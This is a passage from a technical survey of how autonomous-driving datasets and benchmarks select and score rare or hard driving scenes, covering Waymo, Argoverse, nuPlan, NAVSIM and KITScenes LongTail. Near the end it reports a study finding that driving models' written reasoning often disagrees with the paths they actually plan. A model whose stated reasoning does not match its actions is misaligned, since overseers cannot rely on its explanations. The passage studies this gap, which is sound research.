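A program scored every track in each five-second sequence. A track scored higher if it was at an intersection, was in a turning lane, changed lanes, had a high or strongly varying speed, or stayed in view for a long time. Lane changes and turns counted for more because they are rare. The program saved a sequence if at least two tracks scored high enough. The highest-scoring track that stayed in view throughout became the vehicle to predict.

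This search kept 320 hours, almost a third of the driving, so the rules were not very strict. The resulting 324,557 sequences total 451 hours, more than the 320 kept, because consecutive sequences can overlap by half. The team took the training, validation and test sequences from separate parts of both cities, which avoids the shared streets that inflated mapping scores on nuScenes.

### Waymo's database queries

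*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The researchers were mainly interested in interactions, where one road user's behaviour depends on another's. Waymo's recordings were "orders of magnitude larger" than the dataset. If that means at least a hundredfold, the dataset contains at most 1% of the recorded driving.

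Software labelled all the tracks after the drives. A detector proposed 3D boxes in each lidar sweep, a tracker linked the boxes over time, and a third program corrected each object's boxes using all the lidar points from its track. On five clips that several people had labelled independently, the software's vehicle boxes were about as accurate as the human ones. The test was small, and the published comparison covers only vehicles.

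The team then wrote predicates, statements that are either true or false of the tracks at a given moment. One example is "agent A changed lanes at time t". Another is that A and B crossed paths with a certain time gap and difference in heading. Database queries combine such predicates. In plain words, a query for an unprotected left turn, which crosses oncoming traffic without a signal to hold that traffic back, might read:

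- find every moment when vehicle A turned left at an intersection,
- vehicle B drove straight through the same intersection,
- the two approached from roughly opposite directions, and
- their paths crossed with a time gap of less than three seconds.

The paper gives no thresholds, so the three seconds are only an illustration. Suppose a Waymo car is waiting at an intersection when another car turns left in front of an oncoming van. The labelling software turns the recording into tracks. A program then calculates that the car passed the crossing point of the two paths 1.8 seconds before the van, and that their headings differed by 175 degrees. This matches the query, so Waymo cuts out a 20-second clip with the crossing near the middle and marks the car and the van as an interacting pair. If the van had been four seconds behind, the crossing would not have matched this query.

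Waymo also searched for merges, lane changes, turns at intersections, encounters between vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists, close passes and hard acceleration. All the searches together produced 103,354 clips, or 574 hours. Waymo lists the cities as San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View, Los Angeles, Detroit and Seattle.

The benchmark cuts 9.1-second windows from each clip. Software is given about one second of each window and predicts the next eight. In the standard validation and test sets, the windows start 0, 5 and 10 seconds into the clip. Only the second window requires predicting the van's crossing. The first ends at 9 seconds, just before the van crosses, and the third starts at 10 seconds, so the crossing is in the part that the software is given. Those two windows may still contain some of the interaction, since it takes time, but the standard test is less concentrated on the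 mined events than the search suggests. A separate interactive version uses windows starting at 4, 5 and 6 seconds and scores only the two marked road users.

Within each standard window, Ettinger and colleagues also selected up to eight road users for the software to predict, favouring those that did not move in a straight line at constant speed. On the validation set, a program that assumed constant velocity had an average error of 11.0 m for vehicles, while the best learned baseline had an average error of 1.34 m. This gap is wider because the learned model made six guesses and only the closest counted.

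Ettinger and colleagues also checked how much the marked pairs influence each other by measuring how far a model's forecast for one road user changed when the model was given the other's future motion. The change exceeded a chosen level for 73% of pairs in the interactive set and 48% in the standard set. This is good evidence that the queries pick out the right pair within a clip. But both sets come from mined clips, so the comparison does not measure how the clips differ from ordinary driving.

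### The interestingness score in Argoverse 2

Argoverse 2's forecasting dataset replaced the four rules with a broader score. Argo started from fleet recordings that already had tags for interesting or hard-to-predict events, and trimmed each to 30 seconds. A program then scored every track on five dimensions, which Wilson and colleagues describe in words:

| Dimension | What raises the score |
|---|---|
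| Object category | Rarer road users, such as motorcyclists |
| Kinematics | Sharp turns, strong braking or acceleration |
| Map complexity | Complicated lane layouts, intersections, lane changes |
| Social context | Many other road users nearby |
| Relation to the ego vehicle | A path that crosses the ego vehicle's intended route |

The appendix contains no formula, weights or thresholds, so outsiders can't recompute the score.

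From each recording the program took non-overlapping windows of 11 seconds in which at least one candidate stayed in view throughout. The candidate with the highest score became the focal agent, the road user whose movement software must predict in the main test. If a window showed a bus driving straight, a car waiting at a light and a motorcyclist weaving through traffic towards the ego vehicle's route, the motorcyclist would probably become the focal agent. The software receives the first five seconds and predicts the next six. Other road users that stayed in view within 30 m of the ego vehicle count in a second test, which scores several forecasts at once.

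The 250,000 windows add up to 763 hours. To check the score, Wilson and colleagues ran an existing forecasting model on the test set and found that it missed more often on focal agents with higher scores. The score therefore tracks difficulty, at least for that model.

Favouring rare road users still left some types scarce. In one of the paper's experiments, 8,713 of the 9,955 samples were ordinary vehicles, 87 were cyclists and 39 were motorcyclists. With so few motorcyclists, one additional miss raises their miss rate by 2.6 percentage points.

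### Lyft's single route

The ride-hailing company Lyft took almost the opposite approach, repeatedly driving one 6.8-mile (11 km) route between a train station and an office in Palo Alto. *One Thousand and One Hours* (Houston, Chen and colleagues, 2020) released 1,118 hours of this driving, recorded by 20 cars, and describes no mining step. The 26,344 km covered amount to about 2,400 trips along the route, all made between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. from October 2019 to March 2020.

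| Dataset | Hours | Length of road | Cities | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1 forecasting | 320 | 290 km | 2 | Simple rules |
| Lyft | 1,118 | 11 km | 1 | No mining described |
| Waymo Open Motion | 574 | 1,750 km | 6 | Queries for interactions |
| Argoverse 2 forecasting | 763 | 2,220 km | 6 | Interestingness score |

Lyft's dataset has about 100 hours of driving for each kilometre of road, and Waymo's has about 20 minutes. Houston and colleagues argued that the first self-driving fleets would probably serve a few busy routes, where a company can set tighter limits on the performance it needs and estimate the risk of accidents more precisely. The argument is reasonable and favours unmined data. If Lyft released everything it recorded, researchers could count how often cars cut in on its route in the daytime, which they couldn't do with Waymo's mined clips. But Lyft's training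 and test sets differ only in which cars recorded them, so a high score may not carry over to other streets.

### nuPlan's scenario types

Motional built nuPlan to test planners. Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues announced 1,500 hours of driving in *nuPlan* (2021), but *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) gives the total as 1,282 hours. The recordings come from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore.

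In nuPlan, the rules mostly tag clips by type so that a planner gets a separate score for each. A program first computes simple facts across the whole dataset, such as each vehicle's speed and whether it is in two lanes at once. Queries then combine these facts to find moments of each type, and the program adds the ten seconds before and after each match. People check 100 matches for each type. If too many are wrong, the team refines the query or drops the type. The paper gives the limit as a false positive rate "below 90%", but presumably at least 90 of the 100 must be right. This process produced 73 types.

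The paper defines the 14 scenario types used in its planning competition, and some are narrower or broader than their names suggest. "High magnitude speed" starts at 9 m/s (32 km/h). "Waiting for pedestrian to cross" requires a pedestrian less than 8 m away while the car is still moving, so a clip of a driver stopping 10 m away would not match.

Separate scores show weaknesses that can't be seen in an average. These scores, where 1 is perfect, come from closed-loop tests in which other vehicles adjust their speed to the planner's car. The rule-based planner follows its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, while the learned planner imitates human drivers.

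| Type | Rule-based planner | Learned planner |
|---|---|---|
| Behind a long vehicle | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Stationary in traffic | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| High speed | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Starting a left turn | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Starting a right turn | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Waiting for a pedestrian to cross | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| All 14 types | 0.76 | 0.67 |

Both planners would score above 0.9 on a test containing only clips of waiting in traffic and driving behind long vehicles. The overall score depends on how many clips of each type the organisers include, as it did with turns in nuScenes.

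### How NAVSIM removes the trivial scenes

*NAVSIM* (2024) presents a planning benchmark that starts from 120 hours of nuPlan's sensor recordings and discards the scenes that are too easy. A planner sees the sensor data up to one moment and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then drives the car along that path while everyone else moves as they did in the recording. The test therefore measures collisions and progress, but no other road user reacts and the planner can't change its mind. The score for each scene is

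PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP is the car's progress compared with what a rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC is 0 if the car would soon hit something at its current speed and heading, and C stands for comfort.

The filter removes a scene if a car that keeps its speed and heading scores above 0.8, or if the human driver's own path scores below 0.8. Constant velocity is always comfortable, so the formula implies that a scene passes the first condition only if the constant-velocity car would cause a collision, leave the road, come too close to something or make no more than 52% of the possible progress.

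| | All scenes | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and heading | 79% | 22% |
| Human driver | 91% | 95% |

Filtering widened the score gap between a car that ignores the road and a human driver from 12 points to 73. It left about 103,000 training samples and 12,000 test samples, roughly 13% of the frames in 120 hours of driving sampled at two frames per second.

The fall to 22% is partly circular, since the filter removes exactly the scenes in which constant velocity does well. A better check is a small network whose only inputs are the car's speed, acceleration and navigation command. On nuScenes, a similar network had matched planners that used cameras. On NAVSIM's test set, the small network scored 65.6%, while every planner with sensors scored over 83%. NAVSIM also changed the scoring and took the navigation command from the map instead of the human's future path, so the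 difference from nuScenes can't be attributed to the filter alone.

*FlowR2A* (2026) describes NAVSIM's scenes as ones where the plan "cannot be directly extrapolated from history". That slightly overstates their difficulty, since a network without cameras gets two thirds of the points on the benchmark. The filtered scenes remain in use. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (November 2026) describes both the original benchmark and a second version, which adds synthetic follow-up scenes near where the planner's first path ended.

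The filter's second condition is meant to remove scenes with bad labels or no acceptable solution, but it also removes real near misses. If the human's time-to-collision (TTC) score is 0, the formula can't give more than 7/12, or 58%, so the filter removes every scene in which the human came too close to something. It also removes scenes in which the human left the drivable area, perhaps to avoid a crash. Only some of these scenes contain label errors. In the published results, the human driver scores 100% for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision.

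### The case against easy miles

Wilson and colleagues want to encourage methods that stay safe in rare events, instead of rewarding small improvements on what they call "easy miles". They also say a benchmark should be neither too easy nor too hard. Results on Argoverse 1 had stopped improving much by early 2020, so Argoverse 2 lengthened the forecast from three seconds to six and expanded evaluation from one type of road user to five.

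NAVSIM's figures strongly support filtering scenes when the aim is to compare planners. If a trivial rule scores only 12 points below a human on unfiltered scenes, the differences between good planners will be tiny. Filtering also reduces storage, from 2 TB for the original 120 hours to 450 GB for the selected scenes.

Cars drive a lot of easy miles, and a system can fail on them. NAVSIM mainly removed scenes in which the car stood still or drove fast in a straight line. A planner that brakes for no reason on an open road would do so mostly in such scenes, so the fault might barely affect its score. A small random sample, scored separately, would catch such faults. nuImages kept a quarter of its images random for a similar reason.

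### What the rules can't find

A program applies the same rules to every hour of driving, and a company can rerun them on new recordings. Outsiders often can't, because Waymo published neither its thresholds nor the recordings it searched, and Argo did not publish its weights. By contrast, anyone can apply NAVSIM's filter to the open nuPlan data.

Handwritten rules can only find situations that the labels describe. Waymo's motion data has three classes: vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. A police officer waving traffic through a red light appears only as a pedestrian standing in the road, and a mattress has no track. Clips with such things may get in by accident, but nobody can write a rule to find them. Later datasets have used language models to search for situations like these.

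The labelling software also limits what the rules can find. Karnchanachari and colleagues left night and heavy rain out of nuPlan because those conditions would have made the automatic labels worse. In a test on similar recordings, the tracker found and accurately boxed 73% of objects. Many of the other 27% were probably distant or partly hidden, but partly hidden objects can still be important, such as a child emerging from behind a van.

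nuPlan's traffic lights show how a label can erase an event. The software infers their colour from traffic, marking a light green if vehicles are driving through and red if they are slowing down or waiting. A car that runs a red light can therefore make the light green in the labels, and a search for red-light violations would miss it. The inferred colours were right in 68.7% of cases in a manual check, slightly better than the 66.4% of a camera-based detector.

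Searches for extreme behaviour have the reverse problem, because they pick up labelling errors. If a tracker briefly jumps from one pedestrian to another, the label shows someone accelerating faster than a person can. nuPlan contains some pedestrians and cyclists moving at impossible speeds, which its makers attribute to noisy labels. Suppose one track in 10,000 shows real hard braking and another one in 10,000 has a tracking error that looks like it. Half of the clips returned by a search for hard braking will then be wrong, even though almost all the labels are right.

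Checking 100 matches catches this kind of mistake, but it can't find cases the query missed. Karnchanachari and colleagues say that recall, the share of all true cases that a search finds, was less relevant for them. That makes sense for tagging clips, since a wrong tag distorts the score for its type. But because the search may miss cases, the number of clips with a tag doesn't show how common the situation was. Neither Waymo nor Argo compared its mined clips with a random sample of the same recordings, as Sadat and colleagues did for their complexity score.

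Developers can also fit their systems to a published list of definitions. They could run nuPlan's 14 definitions over the training data and train mostly on the matches, although the paper does not report that anyone did. Entrants in the first NAVSIM competition adapted to the scoring formula. The winning team trained its planner to predict the parts of the score for many candidate paths and to choose a path using those predictions. The planner later reached 91.3% on the public test, about seven points above the best baseline. Some of that gain may come from better driving, since the formula rewards avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

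A forecasting model's accuracy also depends on the mix of clips it was trained on. Wilson and colleagues trained a model on Argoverse 1 and tested its three-second forecasts on both datasets. All six of its guesses ended more than 2 m from the correct position in 12% of cases on Argoverse 1 and 26% on Argoverse 2. The mining rules explain only part of this difference, because the datasets also differ in their cities and road users.

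## Waymo's end-to-end dataset and KITScenes LongTail: datasets built for rare cases

To find rare cases for its end-to-end driving dataset, WOD-E2E, Waymo combined rules with a multimodal language model and had people check the results. The model can search images for things that have no label, such as a mattress or a police officer directing traffic, which the rules used for Waymo Open Motion couldn't find. Xu and colleagues described the dataset in October 2025 and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. KITScenes LongTail followed in March 2026 from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, one of the two institutions behind KITTI. Both datasets test end-to-end planners that work from camera images.

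### Eleven categories of rare case

WOD-E2E has 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, split into 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Eight cameras cover every direction. Humans drove in some clips and Waymo's software drove in others. A planner receives images, the car's recent motion and a command to go left, right or straight, and plans the next five seconds. Waymo lists no lidar or object boxes on its dataset page, *End-to-End Driving*, so the dataset can't test detectors.

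The paper and the CVPR abstract by Xu and colleagues both give the total length as approximately 12 hours, but 4,021 clips of 20 seconds make 22.3 hours. Even without the last eight seconds of each test clip, which Waymo withholds, the total is 19 hours. The training clips alone come to 11.3 hours, so the published figure may describe only them.

Waymo sorted its recordings into 11 categories. The supplement by Xu and colleagues lists criteria for ten of them, and the eleventh, "Others", is for recordings that fit none of those ten.

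| Category | What the search looked for |
|---|---|
| Construction | Closures that change the route, uniformed people directing traffic, abnormal road surfaces |
| Intersections | Unprotected turns with poor visibility or heavy traffic, road users breaking the rules, cable cars |
| Pedestrians | People crossing who are hard to see, unexpected or unsafe behaviour |
| Cyclists | Riders losing control nearby, groups of riders |
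| Cut-ins | Oncoming vehicles crossing the car's path, aggressive moves from the next lane |
| Foreign object debris | Animals, large boxes, glass or metal in the road, flooding, roadside fires |
| Multi-lane manoeuvres | Passing blocked vehicles, motorway merges, neighbours coming too close |
| Single-lane manoeuvres | Overtaking on narrow roads, open car doors |
| Special vehicles | Emergency vehicles that block the road or require the car to pull over |
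| Spotlight | Unusual objects found with Gemini, Google's multimodal model |

These criteria go well beyond the three object classes of Waymo's motion data. Waymo credits its automatic labels, which include detections, tracks and maps, with making the criteria possible. Such labels seem unlikely to reveal a uniform or a cyclist losing control, so the language model probably played a larger part in identifying those cases. The paper doesn't specify which criteria the rules handled. It also gives no thresholds for words such as "aggressively" and "narrow", so outsiders can't repeat the search.

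According to the supplement to Xu and colleagues' paper, people chose the Spotlight clips from the results of targeted searches with Gemini. The clips can therefore only show situations that somebody thought to search for and that Gemini recognised. This two-step process also explains why the paper calls the clips "manually selected" while its criteria table describes a Gemini search.

Intersections, debris and pedestrians are the largest categories. The car turns at an intersection in about 30% of the clips and changes lanes in 10.3%. In most of the others it goes straight, including when it brakes hard or swerves. Some cities appear only in the test set, which allows a limited check of whether a planner works in a new city.

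### The 0.03% figure

Waymo estimated how rare such cases are by running its search on a recent set of drives:

| Step | Miles left | Share of all miles |
|---|---|---|
| All recordings | 6,391,012 | 100% |
| After the rules and the language model | 6,888 | 0.11% |
| After human review, which kept 30% | about 2,066 | 0.03% |

Xu and colleagues write that their scenarios occur with a frequency of less than 0.03%. The exact figure is 0.032%, or about one mile in 3,100. Waymo's challenge page, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives less than 0.003%, which is a tenth of the paper's threshold and is inconsistent with the exact figure.

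The figure is the share of Waymo's miles that passed Waymo's filters. It would be higher if Waymo had counted every construction zone, and different if Waymo had driven mainly on rural roads. As with nuPlan's manual checks, reviewers couldn't add anything the search had missed, so the true share of miles that meet the criteria is probably higher.

Counting miles also gives little weight to slow events. A car that waits 20 seconds for a fallen cyclist covers no distance, while one responding to a cut-in at 70 mph covers almost 0.4 miles in the same time.

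Events that make up 0.03% of driving can also be fairly frequent. If each one fills a 20-second clip at 30 mph, or a sixth of a mile, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet one about every three weeks. That seems plausible for an open car door on a narrow street or a difficult merge. Some of Waymo's published examples, such as a car driving against traffic at 70 mph, must be far rarer. The dataset includes both kinds of event, and the overall percentage doesn't separate them.

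### Gemini as a judge of rarity

To compare WOD-E2E with other datasets for end-to-end driving, Xu and colleagues showed front-camera footage from each test set to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their prompt described four levels of rarity, defined by complexity, risk and unusual factors. The model gave each scene a score from 0 to 100, a list of what made it rare and an explanation. The researchers then ranked the scenes in each dataset by score and averaged the top 10%, the top 20% and so on.

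The top tenth of WOD-E2E averaged about 93, and the dataset stayed above the others at every point of the ranking. Its clips had passed two filters for unusual events, so the direction of the result is expected and probably right, but the size of the gap is harder to trust.

Gemini has no record of how often things happen on the road, so it can only assess whether a scene looks unusual. The prompt also mixed rarity with complexity and risk, although a crowded crossing at rush hour is complex and somewhat risky but happens every day. A closely related Gemini model had helped to find the Spotlight clips, so the assessments may be biased towards scenes it had already picked out as unusual. Finally, a front camera doesn't show a cyclist approaching from the side.

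The paper reports no comparison with human scores for a sample of the same scenes, which would have been a useful check. Another option is to calculate rarity from how often words occur in descriptions of the scenes, which relies less on a model's scores.

### Why distance to the recorded path misleads

Open-loop tests usually score a plan by its distance from the path the recorded driver took. This works tolerably well in ordinary driving, where there is often one sensible thing to do, but in an emergency there may be several. If a box lies in the lane and the recorded driver passed 2 m to the left of it, a plan that passes 2 m to the right is 4 m away from the recorded path. A plan that drives straight over the box is only 2 m away, so it gets the better score.

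NAVSIM's formula avoids this by simulating collisions, but it requires the position and future path of every obstacle. Xu and colleagues point out that nobody can draw an accurate bounding box around a flock of birds. They also object that the formula penalises a car for leaving the road even when that is the safest way to avoid a crash. They propose having people judge several possible paths instead.

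### How the Rater Feedback Score works

A labeller watches the whole clip and picks the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the event is visible and the car has begun to respond. A forecasting model then generates up to 64 paths for the next five seconds. A program groups these paths by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and selects a varied set, usually fewer than 12. Labellers choose three paths from this set, including at least one they consider appropriate.

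Each of the three paths starts with 10 points. Labellers deduct two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more when several faults occur together. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. A path whose only fault is a collision would score 8 under these rules, though labellers presumably deduct more in practice.

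The score compares a planner's path with the three rated ones at 3 and 5 seconds. Around each rated path there is a rectangle, called a trust region. At 40 km/h or more it extends 1 m to each side and 4 m forwards and backwards at 3 seconds, and 1.8 m and 7.2 m at 5 seconds. At very low speeds these distances halve. A plan inside the rectangle gets the full rating of that path, and outside it the score falls quickly:

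score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here d is the plan's distance from a rated path divided by the permitted distance. This ratio is calculated both sideways and lengthwise, and d is the larger of the two. A plan at twice the permitted distance gets a tenth of that path's rating. The formula gives one score for each rated path, and the highest counts. The scores at 3 and 5 seconds are then averaged, and any average below 4 is raised to 4.

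Suppose the car in the example is travelling at 50 km/h and labellers rated three paths: passing the box 2 m to the left (10 points), stopping in front of it (8 points) and driving over it (2 points). The recorded driver took the left-hand path, and all sideways distances are the same at 3 and 5 seconds.

| Plan | Distance from recording | Score at 3 s | Score at 5 s | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
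| Passes left, but 5 m ahead at 3 s and 6 m at 5 s | 5 to 6 m | 5.6 | 10 | 7.8 |
| Passes 2 m to the right | 4 m | 0.2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Drives over the box | 2 m | 2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

Distance alone would rank driving over the box first. The Rater Feedback Score correctly ranks passing on the left first, but it gives passing on the right the minimum score because no labeller rated that option. Driving over the box scores slightly higher because at 5 seconds it is just outside the region around the best path. Waymo's challenge page describes a different rule, in which a plan gets the rating of the nearest path. Under that rule, driving over the box would also score 4.

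The researchers compared the metric with a simulation in which the car followed each rated path and other road users reacted. The path with the highest human rating was also the best in simulation in 82% of cases, compared with 51% when choosing by distance error and about 33% when guessing among the three paths. This is good evidence that the ratings are sensible. But the car followed only the rated paths, so the test doesn't show whether a planner's path deserves the same rating as a rated path near it.

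*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) shows flawed plans from three strong planners that all received a perfect 10. One plan fails to yield to a cyclist coming from the left, although the recorded driver yielded. The path that labellers rated 10 has the same fault, so the rating itself was questionable. Another plan heads for the edge of the road in a sharp bend, where small differences in position can matter more than the metric allows. At high speed, the metric's trust region at 5 seconds is 14.4 m long and 3.6 m wide, about as wide as a traffic lane.

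The choice of the critical moment also gives planners a hint, because the car has already begun to respond and its recent motion may show that it is braking. On nuScenes, planners without cameras did well using only the car's motion. Testing such a planner on WOD-E2E would show how much the hint helps there.

### Leading scores in 2026

Waymo ran a competition on the dataset in 2025. Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal competitions for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. The published score is the average over the 11 categories, so a small category counts as much as a large one. These are some of the best results on the hidden test set:

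| Planner | Published | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | June 2025 | 7.99 |
| RAP | October 2025 | 8.04 |
| DriveMA | May 2026 | 8.08 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with adjusted reasoning | October 2026 | 8.14 |
| GGDriver | November 2026 | 8.11 |

*Poutine* (2025) presents the planner that won the competition, a language model that writes out its reasoning before planning. In *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, Seo and Joa (2026) achieved the highest score, using NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1.5 and controlling how strongly its written reasoning influenced the path. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored almost as high without a language model. It processes the parts of the image that each candidate path would pass through in more detail.

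On the scale of 4 to 10, a score of 8.14 is about 69% of the way from the bottom to the top. The path the car actually drove scored only 8.13 on the validation set, according to *Poutine*. It can lose points when it differs from the paths that labellers rated. The test set seems to be harder than the validation set. An earlier version of Poutine scored 8.12 on validation and 7.91 on the test, and Seo and Joa's system fell from 8.30 on held-out validation frames to 8.14. If the recorded path lost a similar amount on the test set, the best planners would already score higher than the real drive.

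That wouldn't make the planners better drivers, because a planner only has to propose five seconds of driving from one moment and never has to deal with the results, while the recorded car got through the whole event. But it suggests that further gains in the average score will become hard to interpret. The best two entries differ by 0.025 points.

Average scores again obscure how much room for improvement remains on unusual objects and cyclists. *DriveMA* (2026) reports 8.06 overall for its smaller model but 7.25 on Spotlight. GGDriver scored 8.77 on construction and 7.85 on cyclists.

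Developers also train directly for the metric. *FROST-Drive* (2026) used a version of the score as its training objective and reached 7.86. Its average distance error over three seconds was 2.5 m, about twice that of Poutine or RAP. The paper describes this as an expected result of favouring safe paths over exact imitation. That may be partly true, but the large trust regions also let a planner be imprecise without losing points.

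### KITScenes LongTail and the 80% rule

KITScenes LongTail is much smaller, with 1,000 nine-second clips, or two and a half hours in total. The team recorded for two years from late 2023, mainly in Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026, *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*). They planned routes with many construction zones and intersections, then selected clips with bad weather, road closures, accidents and roadworks. Of the clips, 500 are for training, 100 for validation and 400 for testing.

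The team also used nuScenes to decide what else counts as long tail. They ranked the values of an attribute, such as time of day or type of manoeuvre, from most to least common, added up the shares until they reached 80%, and treated the remaining values as long tail. Day accounts for about 88% of nuScenes scenes, so it passes 80% on its own, and all driving at night counts as long tail. Driving straight and ordinary turns make up about 90% of manoeuvres, so overtaking and lane changes count too. KITScenes includes overtaking and lane changes at over 100 km/h, while the top speed in nuScenes is about 60 km/h.

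Which scenes count as long tail depends heavily on the reference dataset. In BDD100K, 53% of the labelled frames show day and 40% show night. Together these pass the 80% threshold, so only dawn and dusk would count as long tail. nuScenes is a questionable standard for what is common, because its makers picked the clips by hand and never drove on motorways. Measured against it, overtaking a lorry at 110 km/h would seem rare, though this is routine on a German autobahn.

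The dataset also deliberately includes some ordinary driving at intersections, where a car has several reasonable options and researchers can check whether a planner follows instructions. People wrote an instruction for every clip, such as "overtake truck driving on the right". In some clips, an obstacle or oncoming traffic makes its instruction impossible to carry out, so a good planner has to detect this and not follow the instruction.

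Wagner and colleagues score plans by comparing them with three reference paths per clip. A plan scores 10 points if it follows a path like the expert's, 7 if it makes the same manoeuvre at the wrong speed, and 4 if it takes a reasonable path but ignores the instruction. It scores 1 if it leaves the road without crashing and 0 if it crashes. Jerky or winding plans in the first three groups lose up to two points. A plan that matches none of the references scores 3.5 before such deductions.

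Under the KITScenes LongTail score, unlike Waymo's, a plan can get zero for crashing, but only if one of the clip's three references shows a similar crash. In a simulator, the score correlated more strongly with closed-loop driving performance than distance error did (0.59 versus −0.45, where lower error is better), though the relationship was still fairly loose.

### Models that don't follow their own reasoning

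Several recent driving models generate a written plan before they output a path. Wagner and colleagues tested whether the two agree. In one example, a model produced a plan to slow down and steer slightly left because the right side of its lane was closed, but its path continued straight at the same speed.

The researchers extracted four actions from each written plan: acceleration and steering for the first three seconds and for the last two. They compared these with the actions in the planned path. The table shows results from the August 2026 version of the paper.

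| Model | Driving score | Single actions that agree | Clips where all four agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 56% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.18 | 71% | 33% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 3.65 | 67% | 50% |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 59% | 29% |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.15 | 50% | 3% |

At least one action disagreed in 50% to 97% of clips, depending on the model. The test is strict because "steer slightly left" and "steer left" count as different actions. If each of Alpamayo 2's actions had an independent 56% chance of agreeing, all four would agree in about 10% of clips, not far from the measured 14%. Still, if almost half of a model's stated actions don't match what it does next, they are a poor guide to its driving.

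Wagner and colleagues then compared the models' written actions with their original paths. They fed the written actions into a simple formula for a car's motion and scored the resulting path. This improved the average score for eight of the ten models, which they take as evidence that the reasoning is usually right. Molmo2-ER gained most, from 2.15 to 3.49. Some of this gain may come from the formula, since it always produces a smooth path that a car can drive. Feeding it random actions would show how much. For the two Alpamayo models, which had the best scores, the original paths were better than the written actions.

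Removing the reasoning made little difference. Alpamayo 2 scored 5.10 without it, AutoVLA's score rose from 3.13 to 3.30, and OneVL's fell slightly. Turning the Alpamayo models' reasoning into gibberish made their paths only moderately worse. Seo and Joa similarly found that, on WOD-E2E, reducing the influence of Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning to a quarter lowered the model's score only from 8.24 to 8.14.

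These results weaken another of the paper's conclusions, that reasoning models generalise better to rare cases. Alpamayo 2 did far better than UniAD, an older planner without reasoning, which scored 3.29. But AutoVLA, which also reasons, scored lower than UniAD. Since Alpamayo 2 does just as well with its reasoning removed, its advantage probably comes from its training data or design.

The scores are also low overall. Wagner and colleagues interpret an average of about 4 as safe driving that ignores the instruction, but most of the driving models had a median of 3.5, the score for a plan that matches none of the references. The metric doesn't show whether such a plan is safe or dangerous.

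### Two definitions of "rare"

Waymo defined rarity by listing events and searching for them, and the clips it kept represent about 0.03% of its miles. The Karlsruhe team defined it by what is uncommon in another dataset, so anything in the least common 20% qualifies. Night driving, for example, makes up about 12% of nuScenes, roughly 400 times Waymo's 0.03%, although the nuScenes figure is a share of scenes rather than miles. A planner could therefore do well on many KITScenes clips without encountering an event that Waymo would call rare.

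Anyone can check the 80% rule against public data, but only Waymo can recount its 6.4 million miles. The rule also covers conditions rather than events. Darkness can affect everything a camera sees for hours, and a planner that handles a fallen scooter by day may miss it at night. Developers have good reason to test both conditions and events, but results from the two datasets aren't directly comparable because "long tail" means something different in each.

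### Large training sets beside small tests

NVIDIA's Physical AI dataset is much larger, with 306,152 clips and about 1,700 hours of driving. It has around 75 times as many hours as WOD-E2E and almost 700 times as many as KITScenes LongTail. Schwarzkopf and colleagues contrast large training sets, including this one, with small curated tests such as the other two.

Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *DriveWAM* that their planner performed better each time they increased its training data, from 4,000 to 20,000 and then 100,000 driving clips. They adapted the planner from a model trained to generate video, so it had already learned something about how scenes change.

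But as with BDD100K, size alone provides few rare cases. If Waymo's 0.03% applied to NVIDIA's clips, only about 100 of the 306,152 would qualify. At that rate, collecting 4,021 rare clips without searching for them would mean recording around 12 million clips, or 69,000 hours of driving.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are an example of how developers can use the two kinds of data together. NVIDIA trained version 1.5 on recordings from a vehicle and cameras different from Waymo's. Seo and Joa left the model unchanged, converted Waymo's images to suit it, and used 120 of Waymo's validation frames to train a small controller that adjusts the influence of the model's reasoning. Alpamayo 2 got the highest score on KITScenes without training on that dataset. Small test sets like these are most informative when developers keep them out of training, because models can easily overfit a few thousand clips.

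## The selection methods compared on the same recordings

Comparing two datasets can't isolate the effect of how their clips were chosen, because the datasets also differ in their cities, sensors and labels. Sadat and colleagues at Uber's self-driving division, ATG, kept the recordings the same and changed only the selection. One of them, Raquel Urtasun, had also helped create KITTI.

The researchers started with 140 hours of labelled driving, cut into more than 20,000 clips of 25 seconds, and set aside validation and test data from places not used for training. From the rest they built training sets of 1,000 clips (about seven hours) and 3,000 clips, selecting the clips at random, by active learning, or by scores for the complexity of each scene. They then trained five models on each set. Two of the models only detect objects, and three also forecast where the objects will go.

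### How the complexity scores pick clips

The scores describe the map, the traffic and the recording car's own manoeuvre, including lane curvature, the speeds of other road users, and how many vehicles could cross the car's route. A program computes them from a detailed map and automatic detections and tracks, so it can score clips before anyone labels them.

One score, crowdedness, is the average number of detected objects per frame:

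crowdedness = (1/T) × Σ |D_t|

Here T is the number of frames in the clip, and |D_t| is the number of objects detected in frame t. Another score measures the mix of classes:

class diversity = (1/T) × Σ (1/|D_t|) × Π (1 + n_c)

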